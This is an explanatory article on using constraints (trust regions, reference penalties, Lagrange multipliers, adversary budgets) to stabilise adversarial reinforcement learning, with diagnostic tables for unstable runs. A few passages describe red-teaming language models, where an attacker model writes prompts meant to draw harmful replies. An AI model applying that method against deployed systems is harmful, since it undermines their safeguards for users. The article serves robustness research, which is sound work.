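# Constraints as stabilisers in adversarial reinforcement learning

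## Policies, adversaries and the four things a constraint can limit

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and the outcome receives a numerical score. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Adversarial reinforcement learning adds a second learner, the adversary, which is rewarded when the agent fails. Engineers use it to prepare robot controllers for conditions that a simulator leaves out, and developers of language models use it to find prompts that draw harmful replies and stop them from working. Training is less stable when the opponent keeps learning, and a common remedy is to add a constraint, which is a limit or penalty on some part of the process that varies from one constraint to another.

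### A walking robot and something that pushes it

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained several simulated robots against learned adversaries. One of the robots, Walker2D, has two legs and moves in a vertical plane, with seven rigid links and six motorised joints. Its state is a list of 17 numbers giving the angles and velocities of its parts, and its action is a set of torques, one for each joint. After each time step it receives a reward, which we can think of as the distance it has just moved forward. Training aims to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

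The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A walker needs this randomness to find out whether a different torque would work better in the same posture. Pinto and colleagues used a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units for the policy.

A policy gradient method turns those trials into learning. The walker runs for a while, and the program records which torques it chose in which states and what return followed. It then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that actions with good consequences become more probable. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the gradient in this form:

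$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the expected return and $A$ is the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average from that state. A second network, the critic, learns to predict that average. If the critic predicts a return of 50 from an upright posture and a push-off leads to 58, the estimated advantage is +8 and training raises the probability of that push-off. If the estimate is negative, training lowers the probability.

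Now add the adversary. On Walker2D its action consists of four numbers, a two-dimensional force on each foot. It observes the same state as the walker and receives the walker's reward with the sign reversed, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. With $\mu$ for the walker's policy and $\nu$ for the adversary's, the objective is

$$\max_\mu \min_\nu\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a^{\text{walker}}_t, a^{\text{adversary}}_t)\Big]$$

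The inner minimum selects the pushes that most harm a given gait, and the outer maximum selects the gait whose worst case is least bad. This is called min-max training, whichever player is written first.

Nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Pinto and colleagues train the walker against a fixed adversary for some iterations, then train the adversary against the fixed walker, and repeat. The walker therefore trains only against the worst pushes the current adversary has found so far, not the worst possible ones.

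### Pushes, false readings and prompts

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates an adversary's attacks on the environment's dynamics from its attacks on the agent's observations. A push on a walker's foot or a sudden change in friction is an attack on the dynamics. Either one directly changes the next state, and through it the rest of the episode.

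An adversary that attacks observations falsifies the robot's sensor readings without moving its body. The attack does harm only if the false reading changes the policy's action, so a policy whose actions barely respond to small errors in its readings has a good defence. That insensitivity would not help against a shove. The usual limit on such an adversary is a bound on the size of the falsification, $\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the true reading and $x'$ the false one.

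When the agents are language models, the adversary writes prompts. A language model is also a policy, whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next word or fragment of a word. The attacker writes a prompt, the defender replies, and a judge (a person, a rule or a third model) decides whether the reply counts as a failure. A hostile prompt is a little like a false sensor reading, since both reach the agent through its input. However, a false reading hides a true posture that it would help the agent to know, while a hostile prompt usually hides no such state and is itself the situation the defender has to handle. The size of the attack is also hard to measure, because changing one word can make a harmless request dangerous, and a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged.

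### Equilibrium and exploitability

A contest like this has a natural resting point, the Nash equilibrium: a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) states it as a pair of inequalities, which for the walker become

$$R(\mu^*, \nu) \;\ge\; R(\mu^*, \nu^*) \;\ge\; R(\mu, \nu^*) \quad \text{for every } \mu \text{ and } \nu$$

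where $R$ is the walker's expected return. Any other adversary does the equilibrium gait less damage, and any other gait does worse against the equilibrium adversary. Pinto and colleagues point to earlier proofs that in their game the min-max solution and the Nash equilibrium coincide. Existence is one thing and arrival another. Two neural networks that take turns at gradient steps have no general guarantee of ending up there.

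Rock-paper-scissors is the standard small example. As Murphy notes, its only equilibrium has both players choosing each move with probability one third, for an expected return of zero. If one player always plays rock while the other still mixes evenly, the average score is still zero, so the scores look the same as they would at equilibrium. But an opponent who switched to always playing paper would beat the rock player every time.

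Exploitability measures that openness. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) defines it for a single policy as the amount the other player could gain by switching to a best response, the policy that does best against that single policy. The even mixer earns 0 against constant rock and paper earns 1, so the exploitability of constant rock is 1. Murphy's version averages over both players, which gives one half for the same pair, because the rock player has nothing to gain against an even mix. Figures from different papers are therefore directly comparable only when their definitions match. The one-sided figure is usually the relevant one for judging a finished walker or defender, since nobody deploys the adversary.

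Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the true best response, which in a large game means traversing the full tree of possible play. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) propose training an opponent to approximate the best response. For the walker, this means freezing its policy, training a new adversary against it and recording how far the return falls. That fall is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability, because a better adversary might find a weakness that this one missed.

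### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Several constraints need a measure of the difference between two policies. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the same actions is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It equals zero when the two agree and is positive otherwise. Suppose that in some posture the walker has just two options, to bend the left knee or hold it stiff. The old policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the new one bends the knee with probability 0.9. Then

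$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

A smaller shift, from 0.5 to 0.6, gives a divergence of about 0.020. The change in probability is a quarter as large, but the divergence is about an eighteenth as large. The divergence also depends on the order of the arguments. Reversing them in the first example gives 0.511. If the new policy never held the knee stiff, the original divergence would be 0.693 and the reversed one would be infinite.

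The distance a network's weights have moved does not reliably show how much its behaviour has changed. Murphy illustrates this with bell curves, which suit a walker because torques are continuous. If the average torque shifts by 0.1 and the policy's spread (its standard deviation) is also 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the walker behaves quite differently. With a spread of 1, the same shift gives a divergence of 0.005, and an observer could hardly tell the difference. For a whole policy, the divergence is usually averaged over the states the agent visits, so it can miss changes in rarely visited states. A walker that rarely stumbled during the measurement might change its response to a stumble completely and show almost no divergence.

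Policy drift is movement away from an earlier or reference policy, measured in this way. In *Mirror Learning*, Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022) use the word more broadly, for any measure of change that is never negative, equals zero when the two policies agree and is flat at that point. Because the measure is flat there, a very small step away from the old policy incurs almost no penalty, so penalising drift slows improvement without preventing it. They prove that an exact update that balances value against drift never makes the policy worse in any state. Their proof assumes that the environment's rules are fixed, but for the walker, a learning adversary is equivalent to physics that changes between updates.

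A policy has to drift to improve. A newly initialised walker falls over, and would keep falling if its policy never changed. Drift is harmful when it loses wanted behaviour, as when a walker learns to brace so firmly against pushes that it no longer walks when nothing pushes it. The KL divergence from an old policy can be the same for a walker that has learned to recover from a shove and one that has forgotten how to walk. Interpreting drift therefore also requires a measure of performance, such as the return with the adversary switched off.

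### Putting a price on a limit

Sometimes the constraint should limit a consequence of the policy's behaviour, regardless of how far the policy moves. The walker's builders might accept almost any gait that does not wear out the motors. A constrained Markov decision process expresses this kind of limit; *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites Altman (1999) for the formulation. It adds a cost $c$ and a limit $d$ to the usual states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, reward, discount factor and starting distribution. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return $J_r(\pi)$ among those whose expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ is at most $d$. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a policy can satisfy it on average and still break it badly in particular episodes.

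The usual method of solution folds the limit into the objective by means of a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, an adjustable price:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Suppose the cost limit is 10 and there are two gaits, a fast one with return 100 and cost 12, and a careful one with return 96 and cost 9. Each gait's score is its return minus λ × (cost − 10), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. When λ is 1, the fast gait scores 98 and the careful one 97, so training favours the fast gait even though it exceeds the limit. When λ is 3, they score 94 and 99, so training favours the careful gait. The two gaits score equally when λ is 4/3.

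The common procedure for setting the multiplier $\lambda$, described in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), alternates a step that raises $L$ by changing the policy with a step that lowers $L$ by changing $\lambda$. The multiplier tends to rise while the cost exceeds the limit $d$ and to fall otherwise. The limit affects only the multiplier, because $\lambda d$ is a constant for the policy, so the walker in effect trains on the combined reward $r - \lambda c$, the form that appears in *SHAPO* (2026). The Lagrangian is itself a min-max problem, so adding a multiplier to stabilise adversarial training means optimising a third component alongside the policy and the adversary.

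### What each constraint leaves free

A constraint can be a hard limit or a penalty that the agent may choose to incur. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly distinguishes between a neighbourhood that the next policy must stay within and a drift term subtracted from the objective. The form of a constraint matters less here than what it limits.

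Limits on a single update and penalties for leaving a reference policy are easy to confuse, since both commonly use the KL divergence. Murphy presents an algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, that contains both:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_\pi\; \langle \pi, q_k\rangle - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_k)$$

The first term is the expected value of the actions. The middle term keeps the new policy near $\rho$, which can stay fixed. The last term keeps it near $\pi_k$, the previous policy, which changes with every update. If the walker's probability of bending its knee rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in forty steps of 0.01, no step has a divergence above 0.0006, and the forty divergences add up to about 0.011. But the final policy's divergence from the first is 0.368. A limit on each update could therefore allow every step, while a penalty tied to the starting policy would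 grow throughout.

A limit on a measured cost does not restrict how much the policy can change. The walker can change its gait completely as long as its motors stay cool, and the limit does not cover harm that the cost doesn't measure.

The remaining option is to limit only the adversary, by giving it a budget, which is the largest force, perturbation or edit it may use. Some budget is necessary because, as Pinto and colleagues observe, a strong enough adversary can always stop the walker from walking, and then there is nothing to learn. According to Schott and colleagues, an agent that faces too wide a range of perturbations has to cope with every possible environment at once, and ends up giving equal probability to every action. The original walker already trained under two of the four constraints. Its adversary had a maximum force, and both players learned through trust region policy optimisation,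 which limits the KL divergence of each update.

| Constraint | What it bounds | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| On one update (trust region) | The divergence between the policy just before an update and just after it | Total drift over many updates; whether the change keeps wanted behaviour |
| On distance from a reference policy | The divergence between the current policy and a fixed or slowly changing one, softly if the constraint is a penalty | Which behaviours change within that distance; faults that the reference already has |
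| On a measured cost (Lagrange multiplier) | Expected cost, through a price that rises while the cost is over its limit | How far and how fast the policy moves; harm that the cost does not count; single bad episodes |
| On the adversary (budget) | The largest force, perturbation or edit | How the agent's policy moves; when and where the adversary spends its budget; stronger attacks after training |

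## Finding out why an adversarial run is unstable

Adversarial runs fail in several ways that can look alike on a plot of the agent's return. The curve may swing, stay low, or rise smoothly while the policy becomes useless against any new opponent. A constraint that fixes one of these faults may not fix another, so the cause is worth finding before choosing a constraint.

Some instability has nothing to do with the adversary. Pinto and colleagues note that ordinary training on Walker2D, with nothing pushing the robot, produces a stable walk in only a small fraction of runs. The simplest first check is therefore to set the adversary's force to zero and repeat the run with several random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices). If the results still vary widely, the basic learning set-up is at fault.

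### What the 2017 robot experiments showed

Pinto and colleagues presented the adversary as a way to make training more stable. They used five simulated machines: a pendulum balanced on a cart, a half-cheetah, a swimmer, a one-legged hopper and a walker. For each task they trained 50 policies from different seeds, for 100 iterations on the pendulum and 500 on the others. When tested with no disturbance, the adversarially trained policies had a higher average return than ordinary ones on the four harder tasks. They also varied much less between seeds on some tasks, especially the hopper.

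The best single policies differed less. Adversarial training raised the half-cheetah's best return by about 7%, from 5,093 to 5,444, and the walker's by about 8%, from 5,418 to 5,854. The best returns for the swimmer and the hopper were very slightly lower (354 against 358, and 3,590 against 3,614), and the pendulum scored 1,000 either way. So adversarial training helped mostly by reducing the number of bad runs.

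The experiment used trust region policy optimisation to train both the ordinary and the adversarial policies, so it cannot show how much of the stability came from the trust region. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's turn-taking to fictitious play, a heuristic from game theory that often works in practice but is not guaranteed to converge in general.

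### Circling the equilibrium

The simplest game that fails to settle has one number per player. The agent chooses $x$ to raise $f = xy$ and the adversary chooses $y$ to lower it. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$. Suppose both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same moment:

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x$$

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

$$x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

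The players spiral away from equilibrium even though each follows its own gradient correctly. With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step, so after 100 steps the distance is $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$ times its initial value.

One circuit takes about 63 steps, during which the score $xy$ completes two full oscillations. These become 2.7 times as large over 100 steps, while the average score stays near zero, its equilibrium value. In a training log this looks like a regular oscillation around a flat mean, and heavy enough smoothing makes the run appear to have converged.

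Smaller steps help only partly. If we halve the step to 0.05 and double the number of steps to 200, the distance from the equilibrium still grows by 28%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players circle the equilibrium at a constant distance. Taking turns, so that the adversary responds to the agent's new position, stops the growth in this game, but the distance keeps varying by about 5%. The average position over a circuit is close to the equilibrium, but the last iterate, the policy we have when training stops, can be anywhere on the circle. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) remark in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* that practitioners almost always use the last iterate.

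One remedy is the extra-gradient method. Each player takes a trial step, measures the gradient at the trial position, and applies that gradient from where it started. For our game this gives

$$x' = x + \eta y - \eta^2 x, \qquad y' = y - \eta x - \eta^2 y$$

The additional terms pull both players towards zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance is multiplied by 0.9901 at each step, so the distance falls by about 39% after 100 steps. A penalty of strength 0.1 for leaving the origin produces exactly the same update, which is the basic reason to hope a reference policy will damp oscillation. But in a real problem nobody knows where the equilibrium is. If the reference is at $x = 1$, $y = 0$, the players settle about 0.1 away from the true equilibrium, whereas the extra-gradient method does not introduce this error.

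A policy and a Lagrange multiplier can circle in the same way. When the adversary falsifies observations, the game may also have no point at which training can settle. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) discuss earlier work showing that there is not always a single policy that is best against the strongest adversary in every state. They argue that the exceptional states are very rare in complex tasks, so this is probably not the first explanation to try.

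### When even tiny steps fail

It would be natural to blame neural networks, or noisy gradient estimates, for the trouble in real runs. In 2020 Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, removed both and found that the alternating scheme could still fail. They studied linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state $x$, the agent's action $u$ and the adversary's disturbance $w$. In one dimension:

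$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t, \qquad \text{cost}_t = Q x_t^2 + R_u u_t^2 - R_w w_t^2$$

The agent minimises the total cost and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary's effort, which acts as a soft limit on it. Each policy is set by a single number, $K$ in $u = -Kx$ and $L$ in $w = -Lx$. The state is multiplied by $A - BK - CL$ at every step, so it decays to zero only if that number lies between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the state grows without bound and the cost is no longer well defined.

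Zhang and colleagues give an example with $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$, $C = -0.15$, $Q = R_u = 1$ and $R_w = 2.0736$. The equilibrium is at $K = -5.4957$ and $L = 0.8834$. Suppose training starts from $K = -4.6$ and $L = 0$. The system is then stable without a disturbance, because the state is multiplied by 0.63 at each step. The adversary's updates raise $L$, and once $L$ passes about 2.47 the multiplier exceeds 1 and the system becomes unstable. Zhang and colleagues show that the adversary's problem has no solution against this $K$, so $L$ has no stable value to settle at. Even when they used a step size of $10^{-10}$, $L$ moved straight towards the unstable region.

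Even with a better start, the scheme fails if each player trains for too long on its turn. At $K = -6.6$ the adversary has a best reply, $L = -2.5606$, and the pair is stable. The agent then trains against that fixed adversary. Its cost per unit of squared state is $1 + K^2 - 2.0736\,L^2$, or about $K^2 - 12.6$, which is negative whenever $K$ is between about −3.5 and 3.5. This happens because the game is zero-sum, so the adversary's penalty for effort counts as the agent's gain. The agent can therefore lower its cost without limit by letting the state grow, and $K$ rises from −6.6 towards −2.9, where the system stops being stable.

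The starting policy therefore needs to be more than stable. Zhang and colleagues require robust stability, which roughly means that the controller withstands the worst disturbance the adversary could choose. Equivalently, the $H_\infty$ norm must be below 1. This norm is the largest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, on a scale weighted by the costs. Calculated for their example, it is about 1.33 at $K = -4.6$, 0.95 at $K = -6.6$ and 0.75 at the equilibrium. Values of $K$ from about −8.2 to −3.8 stabilise the undisturbed system, but only those from about −6.7 to −4.9 keep the norm below 1.

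With such a start, training provably works if the adversary trains to its best reply before each limited step by the agent. The agent stays robustly stable throughout and converges to the equilibrium at a rate proportional to $1/N$ after $N$ agent steps. The proof needs an upper bound on the agent's step size, which is about 0.018 for the example started at $K = -6.6$. Limiting the update is therefore part of the fix, although it did not help the bad start on its own.

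The simulation results were less clear-cut than the theorem. Giving each player one step per turn also worked well from a robustly stable start, and so did simultaneous updates. Some schedules with several adversary steps per turn failed even from a good start, and some runs from bad starts happened to succeed. Zhang and colleagues also repaired the bad start by adjusting $K$ from −4.6 to reduce the $H_\infty$ norm until it fell below 1. Alternating single steps then reached the equilibrium quickly.

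In NeurIPS's published reviews of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), one reviewer objected that globally linear dynamics are rare in practice. There is no comparably easy test for a walker with foot contacts and a neural network policy. A rough substitute is to freeze the starting policy, train an adversary against it for a long time, and see whether the return levels off or collapses. If it collapses, smaller updates are unlikely to help, and the agent needs either ordinary training first or a weaker opponent.

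### Too strong to learn from, or too weak to matter

A policy can learn only if some actions turn out better than others. Suppose the adversary pushes so hard that the walker falls within ten steps whatever it does, and every attempt earns a return of about 3. The critic predicts 3, every advantage is close to zero, and so the policy gradient is too. The adversary can reach this point early in training. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) write in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller when a system is hard to stabilise. They add that an adversary of unsuitable strength can even make the final policy less robust.

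In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) sampled the walker's state at 50,000 training steps. Under standard adversarial training, the states spread widely towards failure, with a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. The agent was gathering much of its experience on the ground.

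Their remedy changes the adversary's reward from $-r$ to $-(r + R(s))$, where $r$ is the agent's reward and $R(s)$ is a risk score that rises when, for example, the torso drops below a set height. The adversary loses reward when the walker is about to fall, so it has less incentive to keep attacking. On the same task, they compared weakening the attack in risky states, strengthening it there, and ignoring risk. Weakening it gave the highest return and the least variation over five seeds, while strengthening it severely destabilised training. Reddi and colleagues address the same problem by starting with a random adversary and letting it become more effective as the agent improves.

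The right adversary strength varies greatly from task to task. Wu and colleagues allowed a maximum force of 1.0 on the walker, hopper and cheetah but only 0.005 on the cart and pole. They lowered it in sensitive tasks to keep the policy from collapsing, but 0.005 may have been too low to be useful. On the cart and pole, agents from the standard method scored 497.8 points against a newly trained adversary, while ordinary agents facing no adversary scored 498.5. An adversary that lowers the score by less than a point has almost no gradient to learn from, so a stable training curve against it is not evidence that a stabiliser worked.

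Both faults show up in the spread of each player's advantages. If the spread has collapsed for the agent and its episodes are short, the adversary is probably too strong. If it has collapsed for the adversary while the agent does well, either the adversary is too weak or the agent is already robust at that budget. Training a fresh adversary for longer, first at the same budget and then at a larger one, distinguishes these last two cases.

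### A critic that is out of date

As the adversary learns, it changes the walker's environment, so the critic's predictions become outdated. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 50 from an upright posture, and the adversary then improves until the true average is 30. If two possible torques now lead to returns of 32 and 28, their advantages should be +2 and −2. The outdated prediction makes them −18 and −22 instead, so training makes both torques less likely. The shared error cancels out of this kind of policy gradient over many samples, but in a small batch it can outweigh the difference of 4 between the torques.

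When the critic's target moves too fast, the critic's error usually jumps after each change of turn and then decays. Freezing the adversary for longer than a normal turn tests whether this is the cause. If the error falls and the return then climbs steadily, the target was moving too fast. If the error stays high, the critic has some other problem.

Algorithms that reuse old data keep training on experience with past opponents for longer. Soft actor-critic, which Wu and colleagues used, stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. Their settings give the agent five episodes of at most 500 steps in each of 200 iterations, for a total of at most 500,000 steps. The buffer holds a million transitions, so it never has to discard any. At the end of training, the critic is still learning from transitions that the first, unskilled adversary produced.

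Soft actor-critic also trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial pressure drives the two apart, and then the lower estimate becomes too pessimistic. They add a penalty on the disagreement:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0 - q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right]$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the estimates, $S$ is their average size and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This restrains the critics and leaves the policy free. The table gives the returns they report when a new adversary trains against each finished, frozen agent, as means and standard deviations over five seeds.

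| Training method | How the adversary acts | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training, after Pinto and colleagues | Separate forces | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| Langevin training, after Kamalaruban and colleagues | Agent's own controls | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| Preset schedule of adversary strength | Agent's own controls | 229 ± 24 | 144 ± 71 | 193 ± 14 | 301.1 ± 21.5 |
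| Gradually less random adversary, after Reddi and colleagues | Separate forces | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
| Risk term and critic consistency, added to the method above | Separate forces | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

The new method has the highest mean on every task, but the spreads are wide. On Walker-Run, its lead of 42 points over standard alternating training is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. On the hopper, the standard deviation is as large as the mean.

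There is also reason to doubt the critic penalty in particular, because its recommended weight is only 0.0001. If the critics estimate 60 and 40 and the correct target is 50, their ordinary squared errors add up to 200, while the weighted penalty is 0.0002, a millionth as much. In a separate test of different weights, 0.0001 raised the mean score on all four tasks compared with no penalty, 0.001 lowered it on all four, and 0.01 raised it on all four. A real effect of the penalty would be unlikely to reverse twice, and chance differences between five seeds could easily produce this pattern. Wu and colleagues report that removing either the risk term or the penalty reduced performance, but on this evidence the risk term's effect is more believable.

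### Standing still in the wrong place

A run can also stop moving without having solved anything. Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate this with

$$\max_\theta \min_\omega\; \theta^2\omega^2 - \theta\omega$$

where $\theta$ belongs to the agent and $\omega$ to the adversary. The equilibrium they consider is at zero for both. But both gradients also vanish wherever $\theta\omega = 0.5$. Take $\theta = 1$ and $\omega = 0.5$, for a score of −0.25. The adversary is at its best reply. The agent is at its worst: with $\omega$ fixed, moving $\theta$ to 0 or to 2 would raise the score to zero. It stays put because it sits exactly at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero in both directions. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that, for infinitely small steps, players who start with $\theta\omega$ above 0.5 slide along a circle until they hit this curve, and remain there. The extra-gradient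 method gets stuck as well.

Langevin training adds random noise to each gradient step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta f + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi$$

where $\xi$ is a fresh draw from a bell curve and $\epsilon$ sets the amount of noise, with a matching downhill step for the adversary. The aim is a mixed equilibrium, in which each player has a probability distribution over policies. Noise knocks the agent off the valley floor, and the proof shows that the players then move towards the equilibrium on average.

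Kamalaruban and colleagues tested Langevin training on eight simulated robot tasks, with five seeds each. The executed action combined 90% of the agent's choice with 10% of the adversary's. They then changed the robots' mass and friction and measured the return with no adversary present. They reported that Langevin training was more robust than training with either ordinary or extra-gradient updates, and that it worked on the inverted pendulum, where an earlier method had failed.

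Two details weaken the case that the noise fixed a problem specific to adversarial training. The search over exploration noise covered 24 settings for the proposed method and six for the ordinary one, and the best of each was kept, which favours the method with more attempts. Ordinary training with the noise and no adversary also performed as well as or better than the adversarial methods without noise. Perhaps the noise simply helps the agent explore.

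In the 2026 comparison above, Langevin training scored below standard alternating training on all four tasks. That result is also weak evidence, because the type of adversary probably explains much of the gap. The Langevin adversary acted through the agent's own controls, while the standard method's adversary applied separate forces, which were tiny on the cart and pole task. The only other method whose adversary shared the controls also did badly on that task, scoring 301 points against about 498 for the rest.

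### Old opponents forgotten, and one attack repeated

In rock-paper-scissors, players can keep improving against their current opponent without making overall progress. Suppose each player, on its turn, switches fully to the best reply. The agent starts with rock, the adversary switches to paper, the agent to scissors, the adversary to rock, the agent to paper, the adversary to scissors, and the agent back to rock. The agent's score is +1 after each of its own turns and −1 after each of the adversary's, so it averages zero, but the agent's exploitability is 1 throughout. Original fictitious play damps this cycle by replying to the average of the opponent's past moves, whereas the robot version replies only to the latest opponent.

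Forgetting in neural networks can add to the instability. While the walker practises against pushes to the right foot, updates may overwrite the weights that handled pushes to the left. Saving copies of the adversary at intervals and scoring the current agent against all of them shows whether it now loses to an opponent that one of its earlier versions could beat. If it does, training one policy against the old and new adversaries together helps identify the cause. If the policy learns to handle both, the agent had merely forgotten. If every gain against one worsens performance against the other, the game itself forces the trade-off, as in rock-paper-scissors. Neither Pinto and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report scores against old adversaries. Both test with new ones, which measures robustness but can't reveal forgetting.

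The adversary can also narrow down to a single attack, because it is rewarded for damage but not for variety. Suppose one push lowers the walker's score by 10 points and another lowers it by 9. Under a natural policy gradient, which corrects for how strongly each of the policy's weights affects behaviour, a step size of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the stronger push by $e^{0.1}$ per step. If the odds start even, they reach 148 to 1 after 50 steps. The weaker push has then almost vanished from training, so the walker no longer learns to resist it, even though it is nearly as harmful. An entropy bonus, which rewards the adversary for staying random, holds the odds at $e^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the bonus's weight, or 2.7 to 1 when $\alpha = 1$. A language model used as the attacker can narrow in the same way and may repeat one style of prompt.

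This fault is easy to miss because the agent's return usually looks healthy, rising smoothly as the walker learns to handle the one push it meets. Low randomness in the adversary is a warning but not proof, since an adversary may well have a single best push in each state and a varied repertoire overall. Pinto and colleagues, for example, found that their hopper's adversary pushed horizontally while the foot was in the air and upwards, reducing friction, when the foot was on the ground. A firmer check is to freeze the agent and train several new adversaries from different seeds. If some of them find attacks that lower the agent's return far more than the training adversary's attacks do, the agent has overfitted to a narrow opponent.

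### A table for diagnosis

More than one row can apply to the same run.

| Symptom in the logs | Likely cause | Check that separates it from the others | Constraint that addresses it, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return swings regularly around a flat average | Rotation around the equilibrium | Halve both step sizes and double the number of steps: the swings grow less but continue | A reference penalty can damp it but may shift the resting point; an update limit only slows the growth |
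| Return collapses during the adversary's turn, however small the steps | Starting policy too fragile for the game | Freeze the starting policy and train an adversary for a long time: the return never levels off | Adversary budget; an update limit alone does not help, and a better starting policy may |
| Short episodes, return near its floor, agent's advantages near zero | Adversary too strong | Reduce its force: learning resumes | Adversary budget, or a charge for attacking in risky states |
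| Return is the same with the adversary on or off | Adversary too weak, or agent already robust | Train a fresh adversary for longer, then with a larger budget | None; loosen the budget if it is too tight |
| Critic error jumps at each change of turn | Moving target | Freeze the adversary: the error falls, then the return climbs | A limit on how far the opponent moves per turn; more critic training is an alternative |
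| Flat curves and near-zero gradients, but poor return | Standstill away from equilibrium | Disturb the agent's weights slightly with the adversary frozen: ordinary training then improves the return | None; added noise may help |
| Good scores against the current adversary, poor ones against saved copies | Cycling or forgetting | Train against old and new adversaries together: success indicates forgetting | A reference penalty may slow the loss; keeping old opponents in training is more direct |
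| Return rises smoothly while the adversary's actions become uniform | Collapse onto one attack | Train new adversaries from several seeds: some find much more harmful attacks | An entropy bonus or reference penalty on the adversary |

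## Limiting how far one update can move the policy

A policy gradient update relies on data that the old policy collected, and those data are a good guide only to policies that behave almost like the old one. A trust region keeps the new policy within the range where the data are still useful. This addresses errors made in a single step, but there are other sources of instability when a second player is also learning.

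### Why the estimate holds only near the old policy

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the gain from replacing a policy $\pi$ with another policy $\pi'$ as

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

where $d^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits, with later visits discounted, and $A^\pi$ is the advantage under the old policy. The equation is exact, but it needs states from a policy that nobody has run yet. The usual substitute, the surrogate objective, takes the states from the old policy instead. At the old policy it has the same slope as the true return, so it is accurate for very small changes.

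Larger policy changes can make performance much worse. Suppose an upright walker can take a short stride, which ends the episode with a return of 10, or a long one, which leaves it overstretched. From there it either recovers, for a return of 15, or falls, for a return of 0. The old policy takes the long stride 5% of the time and then recovers 90% of the time, so its expected return is 10.2. An update raises the chance of a long stride to 90%. The policy uses the same network weights for both postures, and the update also happens to lower the chance of recovery to 40%.

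The surrogate predicts a return of 12.8, but the true return is 6.4. The old policy was rarely overstretched, so the surrogate gives the worse recovery a weight of only 5%, while the new policy needs to recover in 90% of episodes. If we make both changes a tenth as large, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.26 and the true gain is 0.20. Making the step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, which is why limiting the step works.

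### The trust region step

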